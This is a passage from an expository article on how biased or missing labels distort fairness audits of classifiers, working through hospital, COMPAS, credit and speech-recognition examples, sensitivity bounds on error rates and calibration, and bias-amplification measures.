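They tested this on credit scores from the American company FICO, treating the repayment probabilities as true and then artificially lowering them for Black borrowers. Under a constraint of equal false positive rates, the real gap in those rates grew from under 0.01 to about 0.04. Two other datasets gave similar results, except that in the German credit data, false records for people over 30 barely changed the true positive rates. There were few unqualified people over 30 to mislabel, and the rates were already high, at 0.923 and 0.845.

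The firm's decisions can get worse even when they still satisfy a fairness criterion. When some positives in group b are mislabeled as negatives, the thresholds rise for both groups, so the firm rejects qualified people it would have accepted with accurate data. The fairness constraints had one clear benefit in the FICO test. Without any of them, the firm's most profitable rule excluded every Black applicant even at fairly low levels of label bias.

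An auditor should be careful about relying on the result for true positive rates, because it requires label errors to be unrelated to the score. The hospital example doesn't meet that condition, since the classifier flagged 80% of diagnosed patients but only 10% of undiagnosed ones. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns more broadly, based on theory and experiments, that enforcing parity constraints without allowing for label errors can do harm.

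### Calibration on the records and calibration on the target

Defenders of COMPAS relied on calibration by group, which they tested against rearrest. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove that this kind of evidence generally does not carry over to the target when label error rates differ by group. ("Group sufficiency" is their name for equal calibration.)

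The two-category case follows from the equation for the recorded base rate in the previous section. Apply it to the people in group g who have score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = f_g + (1 − m_g − f_g) × P(Y* = 1 | S = s, G = g)

Suppose the score is equally calibrated on the recorded labels, so that the left-hand side has the same value, r(s), in both groups. Rearranging gives the true rate:

P(Y* = 1 | S = s, G = g) = (r(s) − f_g) / (1 − m_g − f_g)

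If m or f differs between the groups, the right-hand side generally differs too, and therefore

P(Y* = 1 | S = s, G = A) ≠ P(Y* = 1 | S = s, G = B)

For example, suppose that in both groups, 30% of the people with a certain score have a diagnosis, but doctors miss a quarter of the cases in B and none in A. The true rates are then 30% in A and 40% (0.30/0.75) in B. At a score where 60% have a diagnosis, the true rates are 60% and 80%. If a hospital treated everyone above a certain score, patients in B would need to be at higher risk than patients in A to get treatment.

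Equal calibration on the records does imply equal calibration on the target if the records have the same error rates in both groups. Missed and false positives can also cancel out, but not at every useful score. Suppose A's records are perfect, while B's miss 25% of positives and wrongly list 25% of negatives as positive. At scores where the recorded rate is 50%, the true rate is 50% in both groups. At scores where it is 30%, the true rate is 30% in A but only 10% in B. The errors could cancel at every score only if the recorded rate were the same at every score, and then the score would not help predict who has a diagnosis.

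The proof assumes that, within a group, the chance of a wrong label can depend on the person's true status but not on their other characteristics. It also assumes that the labels carry some information about the target, which in the two-category case means that 1 − m − f is not zero.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model which predicts its training label well tends to be equally calibrated on that label. If the label is biased, successful conventional training will therefore tend to produce a model that is miscalibrated on the target.

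The proposed remedy is a training penalty based on the conditional mutual information I(Y*; G | S), which measures how much information a person's group G adds about the true outcome Y* when the score S is already known. A value of zero means the score is equally calibrated across groups. Because Y* is missing, the method trains two small auxiliary models, one that predicts Y* from the score and one that also uses the group, and corrects both with each group's label error rates. The penalty is the second model's predictive advantage over the first.

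Across eight datasets, the method reduced the calibration gap by up to 7.2 percentage points. On the Adult dataset, which covers the incomes of men and women in the United States, adding the penalty to an ordinary training method cut the average gap from 0.029 to 0.016, compared with 0.013 for a model trained on clean labels. The AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative, hardly changed, going from 0.899 to 0.903.

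On another income dataset, however, the gap grew from 0.030 to 0.054 with one training method. On data about law students, the model with the smallest gap had an AUC of 0.257, much worse than random guessing. The main results also relied on known label error rates and on clean labels for choosing the model's settings. The penalty still generally narrowed the gap when the error rates were estimated, but an auditor who has only the records has no clean labels and would still need a way to estimate those rates.

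### Experiments that add known label bias

Researchers can measure the effect of label bias directly by corrupting labels they are willing to treat as correct. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, described earlier, corrupted only the training labels. The table gives the gap in true positive rates for four of its datasets, by the share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels that it changed to negative. The second column shows how well a model could guess a person's group from their other characteristics, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

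| Dataset and groups | Guessing the group (AUC) | No labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult income, by gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment, by ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The second column largely explains the others. A model can identify a patient's gender almost perfectly from a chest X-ray, so it can learn to predict less disease in women without changing its predictions for men. In the employment data, the model cannot easily tell the groups apart, so the false labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups and the gap stayed small. A small gap can therefore occur when label bias has harmed both groups.

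The study also tested leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data. When 20% of that group's positive labels were wrong, this gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but most of the differences were well within the margin of error. The test labels are "unbiased" only in the sense that nobody altered them, and for COMPAS they are still arrest records.

Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, compared biased label errors with random ones, using 22 types of classifier and 15 datasets. To create the biased errors, they gave 30% of one subgroup wrong labels, mostly in one direction. In health survey data, for example, they relabelled some poor people with high blood pressure as not having it. Because each subgroup was a minority, this changed about 7% of all labels on average and less than 10% in every dataset.

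Biased label errors reduced the AUC of one neural network, ResNet, by 4.4% on average, nearly as much as the reduction of about 5% from random errors in 30% to 40% of labels. Biased errors also widened the gap in true positive rates by 0.216 on average. They harmed classifiers designed to be fair as well, though a demographic parity constraint was generally more robust than an equalised odds constraint, which is consistent with Liao and Naghizadeh's theory.

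Overall performance was a poor guide to this damage. In census data on unemployment, accuracy stayed at about 97% while the disparity for logistic regression rose from about 0.16 to 0.79. So few people in that dataset are unemployed that a classifier can miss most of them in one group and still be right nearly all the time. Random errors sometimes increased disparities too. In data on American colleges, random errors in 30% of labels nearly doubled one classifier's equalised odds gap, from 0.065 to 0.124. Jackson and colleagues attribute such effects to differences in base rates, because the same rate of error does more damage where positives are rare.

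These experiments mostly concern the classifier. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, examine the audit itself by scoring the same classifiers on both clean and biased test labels. They used records of students in Portugal and at the Open University, in which male and female students passed at similar rates. To bias the labels, they subtracted marks from the male students before applying the pass mark, so some who had passed were labelled as failing.

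The biased labels changed the measured accuracy and equalised odds but had no effect on demographic parity. They also changed the ranking of eight methods for reducing bias. One of the best methods on the clean labels changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group until both groups have similar pass rates. It appeared to perform badly on the biased labels because its corrections counted as mistakes. Removing the student's sex from the data appeared to work well on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the clean ones. The experiment somewhat favours methods that equalise pass rates, since the researchers chose data in which the groups really were about equal.

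Li and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared five strategies for choosing which new cases to collect. Collecting the cases the model was least certain about gave the smallest gap in accuracy between men and women when measured against the recorded labels, but the largest when measured against the target.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation of why reducing bias can make a model more accurate when it is tested on unbiased data. The familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy may therefore come partly from measuring accuracy against biased labels.

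### A gap that came from the transcripts

Biased labels can also create a disparity where the software treats people equally. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on recordings of 112 students from urban and rural India, all of whom spoke English as a second language. The recorded label was a human transcript. The usual metric is the word error rate:

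WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substitutes, deletes and inserts relative to the transcript, and N is the number of words in the transcript.

The freelance transcribers lived in cities and had done similar work before. They corrected the speakers' grammar, although the researchers had told them not to. Suppose a student says "she go to market yesterday" and the transcriber writes "she went to the market yesterday". Software that reproduces the student's words exactly would be scored as making one substitution and one deletion in six words, an error rate of 33%.

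Rural students used more non-standard grammar, so their transcripts were corrected more often, and the software appeared to work much worse for them. The researchers then checked the transcripts against the recordings, first undoing the grammatical corrections and then restoring fillers such as "umm" and half-finished words. The error rate fell only for rural students, and the gap between rural and urban students disappeared.

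This study was small, and the people who cleaned the transcripts also ran the audit. It does not show that other reported gaps in speech recognition are false. Mishra and Gorana set out to repeat an American audit that found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, but they did not examine that audit's transcripts. An auditor can easily check for the mechanism they found by listening to a sample of recordings from each group. In other settings, correcting for label bias can even reverse a gap, as in a hiring study discussed later.

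### The metrics side by side

The table shows how errors in one group's labels affect the metrics for that group. It lists missed positives and false positives separately because they can offset each other.

| Metric | Uses the label? | Effect of missed positives | Effect of false positives in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | No | None | None |
| True positive rate | Yes | Too high if the classifier flags hidden positives less often than recorded ones; correct if equally often | Too low if the classifier flags wrongly listed people less often than true positives; correct if equally often |
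| False positive rate | Yes | Too high if the classifier flags hidden positives more often than true negatives; correct if equally often | Too low if the classifier flags wrongly listed people more often than other negatives; correct if equally often |
| Equalised odds | Yes | Can show a false gap or hide a real one, through either rate | Can show a false gap or hide a real one, through either rate |
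| Predictive value of a flag | Yes | Too low if the classifier flags any hidden positives | Too high if the classifier flags any wrongly listed people |
| Calibration by group | Yes | True risk is higher than the records show at scores where positives are hidden | True risk is lower than the records show at scores where people are wrongly listed |
| Accuracy | Yes | Too high if the classifier flags fewer than half of the hidden positives; too low if more than half | Too low if the classifier flags fewer than half of the wrongly listed people; too high if more than half |

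Label errors cannot change demographic parity, so it cannot be used to detect them. In both worlds of the hospital example, the classifier flags 38% of group A and 31% of group B. To treat that difference as evidence of biased labels, an auditor must already have grounds to believe that the groups are equally ill.

Demographic parity is calculated without labels, but the classifier's flags may still depend on biased ones. A classifier trained on records that miss illness in B will tend to flag too few people in B. In the Fault Lines experiments, biased training labels widened the demographic parity gap by up to 0.143. The metric correctly measures how many people the classifier flags, but it cannot identify the cause.

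Selection bias can distort the metric too. In another experiment, Legast and colleagues removed some male students from the data, removing weaker students more often. The remaining men had better marks than men in general, so classifiers appeared closer to parity than they would have with everyone included.

Parity does not show that the labels are sound either. The hospital could lower the threshold for group B until it flagged 70 more people, so that 38% of each group was flagged. If all 70 were healthy, the classifier would still find only 250 of B's 400 ill people, and its false positive rate for B would rise from 0.10 to 0.22.

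## How much label bias would overturn the finding

The hospital's auditor could correct the metrics with simple arithmetic if they knew how many people in group B were ill but undiagnosed, and how many of those people the classifier had flagged. The records contain neither number, and collecting more records of the same kind would not provide them.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose that doctors miss some cases but never diagnose a healthy person. Let x stand for everything the file contains about a patient, such as age, symptoms and test results. Let m_g(x) be the share of ill people with those characteristics in group g whom the records miss. Then:

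P(Y = 1 | x, g) = (1 − m_g(x)) × P(Y* = 1 | x, g)

The data determine only the left-hand side. If 30% of the group B patients with certain symptoms have a diagnosis, it may be that 30% are ill and doctors found them all, that 40% are ill and doctors missed a quarter of them, or that 60% are ill and doctors missed half. Any illness rate and detection rate with the same product fit the records equally well. With ten million patients, the auditor could measure the 30% very precisely but still not know which explanation was true.

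The same problem arises in machine learning when only some positives are labeled and all other cases are unlabeled. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that the share of positives cannot be identified from such data alone, because few labels can mean either that positives are rare or that they are seldom labeled. The share can be estimated under extra assumptions, which a later section examines.

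The records rule out some explanations. If 30% of patients with certain symptoms have a diagnosis, doctors cannot have missed more than 70% of the ill ones, because that would require more ill people than patients. Favier and colleagues derive stricter limits by assuming that two groups have the same true base rate and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's true status and group. In one of their example datasets, the shared base rate must lie both between 1/3 and 5/6 and between 1/6 and 2/3. Any value from 1/3 to 2/3 satisfies both, so biased labels could have produced those data. For another dataset, their theorem makes that explanation improbable. This kind of check can count against the idea that the groups have equal base rates and the labels are biased, but passing it only means that the idea remains possible.

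### Six metrics that could not tell the difference

In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues (2018) tested whether six fairness metrics respond differently to biased labels than to a real difference between groups. They used data on about 130,000 Americans, each scored from 0 to 1 on how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. They treated these scores as the truth and labeled anyone above 0.5 as positive, which included 54% of the white people and 12% of the Black people.

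To bias the labels, the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.3 for white people and raised it to 0.7 for Black people. To bias the sample, they kept 80% of the high-scoring white people but only 20% of the low-scoring ones. They made four datasets, one with neither bias, one with biased labels, one with a biased sample and one with both, and trained a classifier on each. They compared the two groups' average predictions, average prediction errors, true positive rates, false positive rates and shares flagged, and measured how much information the predictions carried about race.

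They ran the test twice. In one version, they used only white people and assigned "race" at random, so the two groups had equal base rates. All six metrics correctly ranked the clean dataset as the least biased, and five ranked the dataset with both faults as the most biased. In the other version, they kept the real base rates of 54% and 12%. All six metrics indicated significant bias in the clean dataset, and adding label bias barely changed most of the metrics' values.

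Hinnefeld and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics could distinguish bias from a legitimate difference in base rates. They used one dataset and one kind of classifier, and the scores they treated as true came from another model. A real auditor is in a harder position because they have no clean version of the data for comparison. Hinnefeld and colleagues advise auditors to start with an expectation about the true base rates, but people disagree about those rates when the labels may be biased.

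### Bounding the true metrics

The auditor can instead ask how much label bias it would take to change the finding. This is a sensitivity analysis: it recalculates a result under a range of assumptions about something nobody has measured. Medical and social researchers use the same approach to report how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain away a result. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, adapted it to criminal risk scores. (Fogliato also led the study of violent incidents described earlier.)

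The method starts with one group's labels and predictions. The table below shows them for group B in the hospital example. Each p is a share of the whole group. The first digit of the subscript is the recorded label and the second is the prediction, so p₀₁ is the share recorded as negative but flagged.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as negative | p₀₀ = 0.63 | p₀₁ = 0.07 |
| Recorded as positive | p₁₀ = 0.06 | p₁₁ = 0.24 |
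| Truly negative | p₀₀ − α₀ | p₀₁ − α₁ |
| Truly positive | p₁₀ + α₀ | p₁₁ + α₁ |

Here α is the share of the group who are hidden positives. It is the sum of α₁, the share the classifier flagged, and α₀, the share it did not. Correcting the records moves these people from the negative row to the positive row but keeps them in the same column, because the predictions do not change.

α is a share of everyone in the group, whereas m is a share of the ill. In world 2, doctors missed 100 of group B's 400 ill people, so m is 0.25, but α is 100/1,000, or 0.10. Multiplying the recorded base rate by m/(1 − m) converts m to α.

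From the lower half of the table, the true false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value are:

FPR* = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

FNR* = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

PPV* = (p₁₁ + α₁) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The auditor chooses a value for α and then considers the two extremes, where the classifier flagged all of the hidden positives or none of them. This gives the bounds:

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

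p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR* ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

p₁₁ / (p₀₁ + p₁₁) ≤ PPV* ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The auditor then repeats the calculation with larger values of α until the finding changes. The value at which it changes is the tipping point.

### The hospital's bounds

With α = 0.10, these formulas give impossible values for group B: the lowest false positive rate is −0.05 and the highest predictive value is 110%. The formulas allow for the classifier having flagged all 100 hidden positives, but it flagged only 70 people whom the notes list as healthy. The paper's supplement states that α must not exceed p₀₀ or p₀₁, which prevents this problem. When α exceeds either one, the auditor has to restrict the range, here by letting the number of flagged hidden positives run from 0 to 70.

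| Group B, with 100 hidden positives | None flagged | 10 flagged | 21 flagged | 70 flagged | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.117 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Predictive value of a flag | 77% | 81% | 84% | 100% | 84% |

If doctors missed 100 ill people in group B and none in group A, B's true positive rate is below A's 0.80 even in the best case, so the auditor can reject the finding of equal true positive rates without knowing which people the doctors missed. The false positive rates match if the classifier flagged 10 of the missed people, and the predictive values match if it flagged 21, so no single number of flagged people makes the classifier fair by every measure.

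Suppose the auditor counts a gap of 5 percentage points or more as unfair. With n hidden positives in group B, the true positive rate is lowest if the classifier flagged none of them. It is then 240/(300 + n), which falls to 0.75 when n is 20, or 6% of the group's ill people. Once n is above 70, the highest possible rate is 310/(300 + n), which drops below 0.75 when n reaches 114, or 28% of the ill. The auditor should report both thresholds. From 20 hidden positives the finding could be wrong, depending on whom the doctors missed, and from 114 it must be wrong.

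All of this assumes that group A's notes are complete. If doctors also missed 50 ill people in A, the classifier's true positive rate for A could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.82. That range overlaps with B's range of 0.60 to 0.775, so the two rates could be equal.

### COMPAS if reoffending were equal

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would follow if white defendants had reoffended just as often but police hadn't arrested the additional reoffenders. That means setting α to 0.12 for white defendants, with police missing about 23% of those who reoffended. Unequal base rates make it impossible to equalise every metric, so one might expect the disparities to disappear once the base rates are equal.

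This level of label bias cannot close the gap in either false positive or false negative rates, however the hidden reoffenders are distributed between high and low scores. With ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for white defendants would be between 5% and 29%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The false negative rate for white defendants would be between 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for Black defendants.

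Most distributions make the gaps wider. What matters is the share of hidden white reoffenders who had a score of 5 or more.

| Hidden white reoffenders who scored 5 or more | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23% | Narrower than recorded | Wider |
| 23% to 52% | Wider | Wider |
| Over 52% | Wider | Narrower |

The dividing lines come from the recorded rates for white defendants. A score of 5 or more went to 23% of those with no new arrest and 52% of those with one. The two gaps cannot both narrow, whatever the value of α. The false negative gap narrows only if COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to hidden reoffenders more often than to those police caught, which the researchers consider unlikely.

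They also examined other classifiers on the same data, each of which flagged about 30% of defendants. For COMPAS with a higher cut-off and for an ordinary statistical model, no distribution of hidden reoffenders equalised the error rates, even with α as high as 0.2. For two classifiers designed to equalise error rates on the recorded labels, the error rates on the true outcomes could be equal once α exceeded 0.08.

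### Calibration is easier to overturn

The defence of COMPAS relied on calibration, which researchers commonly test by fitting a statistical model that predicts rearrest from the score and the defendant's race. The tool passes if race adds nothing detectable to the prediction. Fogliato and colleagues repeated this test after relabelling some white defendants as hidden reoffenders. They chose those with the highest scores and then those with the lowest, to find the most extreme results.

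COMPAS fails the test for some choices of hidden reoffenders when α is only 0.04, and for every choice when α is about 0.07. These values correspond to police missing about 9% and 15% of white reoffenders. The test is so sensitive because every hidden reoffender, whatever their score, raises the true reoffending rate for white defendants, while the rate for Black defendants stays the same.

Another version of the test compares rearrest rates separately at each of the ten scores. COMPAS passed it easily on the recorded labels, but would have failed if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 were hidden reoffenders. When the researchers allowed at most one hidden reoffender for every ten recorded ones at any score, COMPAS would have failed with 30 hidden reoffenders. ProPublica's data include 2,454 white defendants, so 30 is about 1% of them.

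A significance test checks whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, and with enough data it will detect a gap too small to matter. The tipping point therefore falls as the sample grows, so a low one may partly reflect a large sample. An auditor can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a gap would be unacceptable, as in the hospital example.

A law article, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), states as fact that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. The sensitivity analysis makes this claim testable with evidence about policing. If the records for Black defendants are complete, calibration must fail once police have missed about 15% of white reoffenders.

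### When the audit finds bias

Label bias can also cast doubt on a finding that a tool is unfair. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had reported that its risk assessment tool appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they built a similar one from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Their version also appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk, because at a given score white offenders were less likely than Black offenders to have a recorded new offence.

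In their analysis, 13,552 of 31,607 white offenders had reoffended according to the records. If another 1,001 had done so without getting caught, the tool could pass the calibration test. That would mean police missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders, assuming again that they missed no Black ones. With considerably more label bias, the tool could be underestimating the risk of white offenders.

The result matters because the obvious remedy would be to lower the scores of white offenders, which would widen the racial difference in how courts treat people. If arrest records are even slightly less complete for white offenders, the tool may not have the fault that this remedy is meant to correct. The figure of 1,001 assumes the most favourable distribution across the scores, so it shows only that label bias could explain the whole disparity.

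### Relaxing the assumptions

The main analysis assumes that nobody has a false arrest on their record, so f is zero, and that the records of Black defendants contain no errors. Fogliato and colleagues themselves call these simplifications "implausible in practice". The bounds apply to each group separately, so an auditor can drop the second assumption by choosing a value of α for each group. The comparison then becomes less certain, as it did when group A also had hidden positives. The researchers show that an auditor who knows only that police catch Black reoffenders more often cannot tell whether the true gap in false negative rates is larger or smaller than the recorded one.

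Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues developed a general version in *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) that does not require new algebra for each assumption. The auditor draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing which quantities affect which, and sets a limit on the overall share of wrong labels, P(Y ≠ Y*). The auditor can also add assumptions, such as ruling out false positives. A computer then finds the smallest and largest values the metric could take across all causal models that fit the data and the assumptions. The method needs only the groups, labels and predictions, and Fawkes and colleagues have released software and a website for it.

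On the COMPAS data, their program reproduced the bounds given above. When they then assumed that, within a group, a reoffender's chance of going unrecorded did not depend on that person's characteristics, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value, the recorded rate. Liao and Naghizadeh's result for true positive rates relies on much the same assumption.

In the hospital example, suppose the auditor assumes that doctors missed ill people in group B at random. The classifier should then have flagged 80% of the hidden positives, the same share as for diagnosed patients. With 100 hidden positives, that would be 80 people, but it flagged only 70 people without a diagnosis, so the assumption is inconsistent with the records. With 50 hidden positives, the classifier would need to have flagged 40 of them, which is possible, and the auditor would see no sign in the records that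 the assumption might be false. Fawkes and colleagues advise running the analysis with as few assumptions as possible first, then adding others to see which ones the result depends on.

Their method also covers selection bias and the effects of an organisation's own policies. A bank that charges one group higher interest, for example, makes that group more likely to default. Fawkes and colleagues judged that 69% of the standard fairness datasets linked to a real decision had a proxy label, and that 61% had all three problems. In a test on the Adult income data, they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. For a classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds, the true gap could then take the largest possible value.

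Across 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust criterion, as expected, because it does not use the label. Equal predictive values were the most fragile. Equalised odds was more fragile than either error rate alone because it was measured by the larger of the two error-rate gaps.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* covers a case with less uncertainty, because a bank knows the outcome of every loan it made and all the hidden positives are among the people it turned down. Suppose 240 people in a group receive loans and repay them, and a model estimates that 300 people in the group would repay if given loans. The measured true positive rate is 240/300, or 0.80. If 400 would actually repay, the true rate is 0.60. The paper shows that the measured rate always equals the true rate multiplied by the ratio of actual to estimated positives, here 400/300. The auditor needs to know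 only how many hidden positives there are, because the classifier rejected all of them.

### Choosing a plausible amount of label bias

A tipping point is useful only when compared with the amount of label bias that probably exists. Evidence about that amount has to come from outside the audit, and it should concern the same outcome in a similar population. It also has to indicate which group's records are worse, since the COMPAS analysis would give a different result if police were more likely to miss Black reoffenders.

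In medicine, researchers can check a sample of records against a better test. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* does this for diagnoses of hepatitis C. In its worked example, the records included 74% of true infections among white patients and 93% among non-white patients, so m is 0.26 and 0.07. But only 38% of the white patients with a recorded diagnosis actually had the infection, so an analysis that assumed no false positives would be badly wrong. These figures illustrate the method and are not reliable estimates, because the researchers enlarged their validation sample a hundredfold to have enough people in each group. They used the error rates to simulate 1,000 possible sets of true outcomes and reported the range that contained 95% of the results, rather than considering only the extremes.

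*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which aims to correct biased models, takes its label error rates from the same kinds of sources. A developer either sets the rates using knowledge of the field or estimates them from a small subset of people who have both a biased and an unbiased label.

Crime has no equivalent of a blood test, but surveys ask people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether the police found out. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) used such a survey to estimate how likely each kind of violent offence was to reach the police. They scaled up the offences in police records to allow for the unreported ones. About half of violent offences reached the police, and about one in five led to an arrest.

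| Share of all offences that led to an arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Sex offences | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 17% | 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 34% | 25% |
| Simple assault | 22% | 18% |
| All | 21% | 17% |

The overall figures have standard errors of 7 and 5 percentage points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the circumstances of the crime, the researchers found a clear difference only for robbery, where white offenders were more likely to be arrested. This evidence does not support the assumption in the COMPAS analysis that police miss more white reoffenders than Black ones. For violent crime, the bias seems to be small or in the opposite direction.

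Like the earlier arrest figures, these rates are per offence, so repeat offenders have several chances to be caught. After three independent offences, police would have arrested about 51% of white reoffenders and 43% of Black reoffenders at least once, so the records would miss around half of each group. A sensitivity analysis for violent reoffending should therefore use large values of m for both groups and allow m to be higher in either one.

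For drug offences, the evidence tends to support the assumption in the COMPAS analysis. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. If these surveys are right, arrest records must miss more than half of white drug offenders, even if they include every Black one. That is more than double the 23% needed to equalise reoffending in the COMPAS data. An auditor should therefore choose separate values of α for drug offences and assaults.

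An audit can also use an outcome with less room for bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats outcomes that do not depend on police resources, such as whether a defendant failed to appear in court, as more reliable. A court can record missed hearings for every released defendant, so α should be small. But this audit tests a different prediction, and a tool that predicts missed hearings fairly may still predict crime unfairly.

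### The objection that the bounds are too wide

The bounds are often very wide. COMPAS has a recorded AUC of about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants. With α at 0.05, the true value for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With α at 0.12, it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84, which is very good. A critic could reasonably say that an auditor learns nothing from bounds this wide, and that anyone who dislikes an audit could use the method to dismiss it.

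The second complaint is fair when someone quotes only a low tipping point. Twenty badly placed hidden reoffenders would break COMPAS's calibration, but that is not evidence that they exist. Anyone who rejects an audit on these grounds should show that label bias of the required size and direction is plausible.

The range is wide because every value in it is consistent with the records. The auditor could get a single corrected figure only by assuming something about the hidden positives. Even wide bounds can show that one group's rate is higher than another's. In the COMPAS data, the possible false positive rates for white defendants covered 24 percentage points at α = 0.12, and all of them were below the rate for Black defendants.

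The extremes are unlikely too, since they require the classifier to have flagged all the hidden positives or none. Fogliato and colleagues simulated cases in which the chance of getting caught rose or fell with a person's risk. The hidden reoffenders always included people with high scores and people with low scores, so the researchers describe their worst-case bounds as probably too cautious.

An auditor who knows something about the setting can narrow the range. Suppose doctors missed 50 ill people in group B and none in A. With no further assumptions, B's true positive rate is between 0.69 and 0.83, so the classifier might work worse for B than for A or slightly better. But undiagnosed patients probably have less obvious symptoms than diagnosed ones and more symptoms than healthy people. If so, the classifier should have flagged between 10% of them, its rate for healthy people, and 80%,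 its rate for diagnosed patients. That is 5 to 40 of the 50, which puts B's true positive rate between 0.70 and 0.80. The classifier is then no better for B than for A and may be up to 10 percentage points worse. A doctor could challenge the assumption about symptoms, and the auditor could test it by examining a sample of the patients without a diagnosis.

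## Measuring what the classifier adds to the labels

An auditor can also leave the records as they are and measure how much disparity the classifier adds. Suppose diagnosis rates differ by 10 percentage points between two groups and the classifier's flag rates differ by 20. Even if the diagnoses are wrong, they do not account for the extra 10 points.

### Bias amplification

Bias amplification is the amount by which the association between group and outcome is stronger in a classifier's predictions than in the recorded labels. Zhao and colleagues introduced a measure of it for image recognition in 2017, and Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, corrected several faults in that measure. For each group g, their version starts with the difference between the share flagged and the share recorded as positive:

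Δ_g = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − P(Y = 1 | G = g)

If recorded positives are more common in group g than in the whole dataset, extra flags exaggerate the association, so Δ_g keeps its sign. Otherwise its sign is reversed. The measure is the average of these values over the groups. It is positive if the classifier exaggerates the association and negative if the classifier weakens it.

Wang and Russakovsky give the example of 80 photographs in which 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men are painting. Suppose a classifier is right about every man but labels all 40 women as painting. Δ is 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25 for women and 0 for men, so the amplification is 0.125. If the classifier instead found only 20 of the 30 women who were painting, the amplification would be −0.125. It would get 10 women wrong either way, so comparing its accuracy on men and women would not show whether it had exaggerated the association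 or weakened it.

In the hospital example, doctors diagnosed 40% of group A and 30% of group B, and the classifier flagged 38% and 31%. Δ is −0.02 for A and 0.01 for B. The sign for B is reversed before averaging because diagnoses are less common in that group, so the average is −0.015. The gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points in diagnoses to 7 in flags. The gap shrinks whenever an imperfect classifier has equal error rates in both groups, because the gap in flags then equals the gap in diagnoses multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Here that is 10 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 7 points.

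The direction of bias matters when software predicts the group as well as the outcome. In one set of photographs, men appeared in 70% of the images labelled as containing a keyboard. Among the images where the software predicted a keyboard, it predicted a man in 83%. This increase could come from predicting keyboards too often in pictures of men, or from predicting men too often in pictures of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two separately and found that the software predicted a keyboard in 0.20% of pictures of men, although 0.32% were labelled as containing one. The exaggeration therefore came from its predictions of gender. If a classifier predicts only the outcome, the auditor needs to measure only the direction from group to outcome.

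Amplification can also come from the choice of cut-off. The same software predicted a man in 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the predicted share matched the true one, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. They also found that amplification can vary a lot between training runs of the same model, so a single run is weak evidence.

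They report that COMPAS shows almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, despite a large gap in false positive rates. But in ProPublica's counts, COMPAS gave a score of 5 or more to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. That 24-point gap is twice the 12-point gap in new arrests, yet the amplification is 0.06 on Wang and Russakovsky's measure, which looks small for a doubling.

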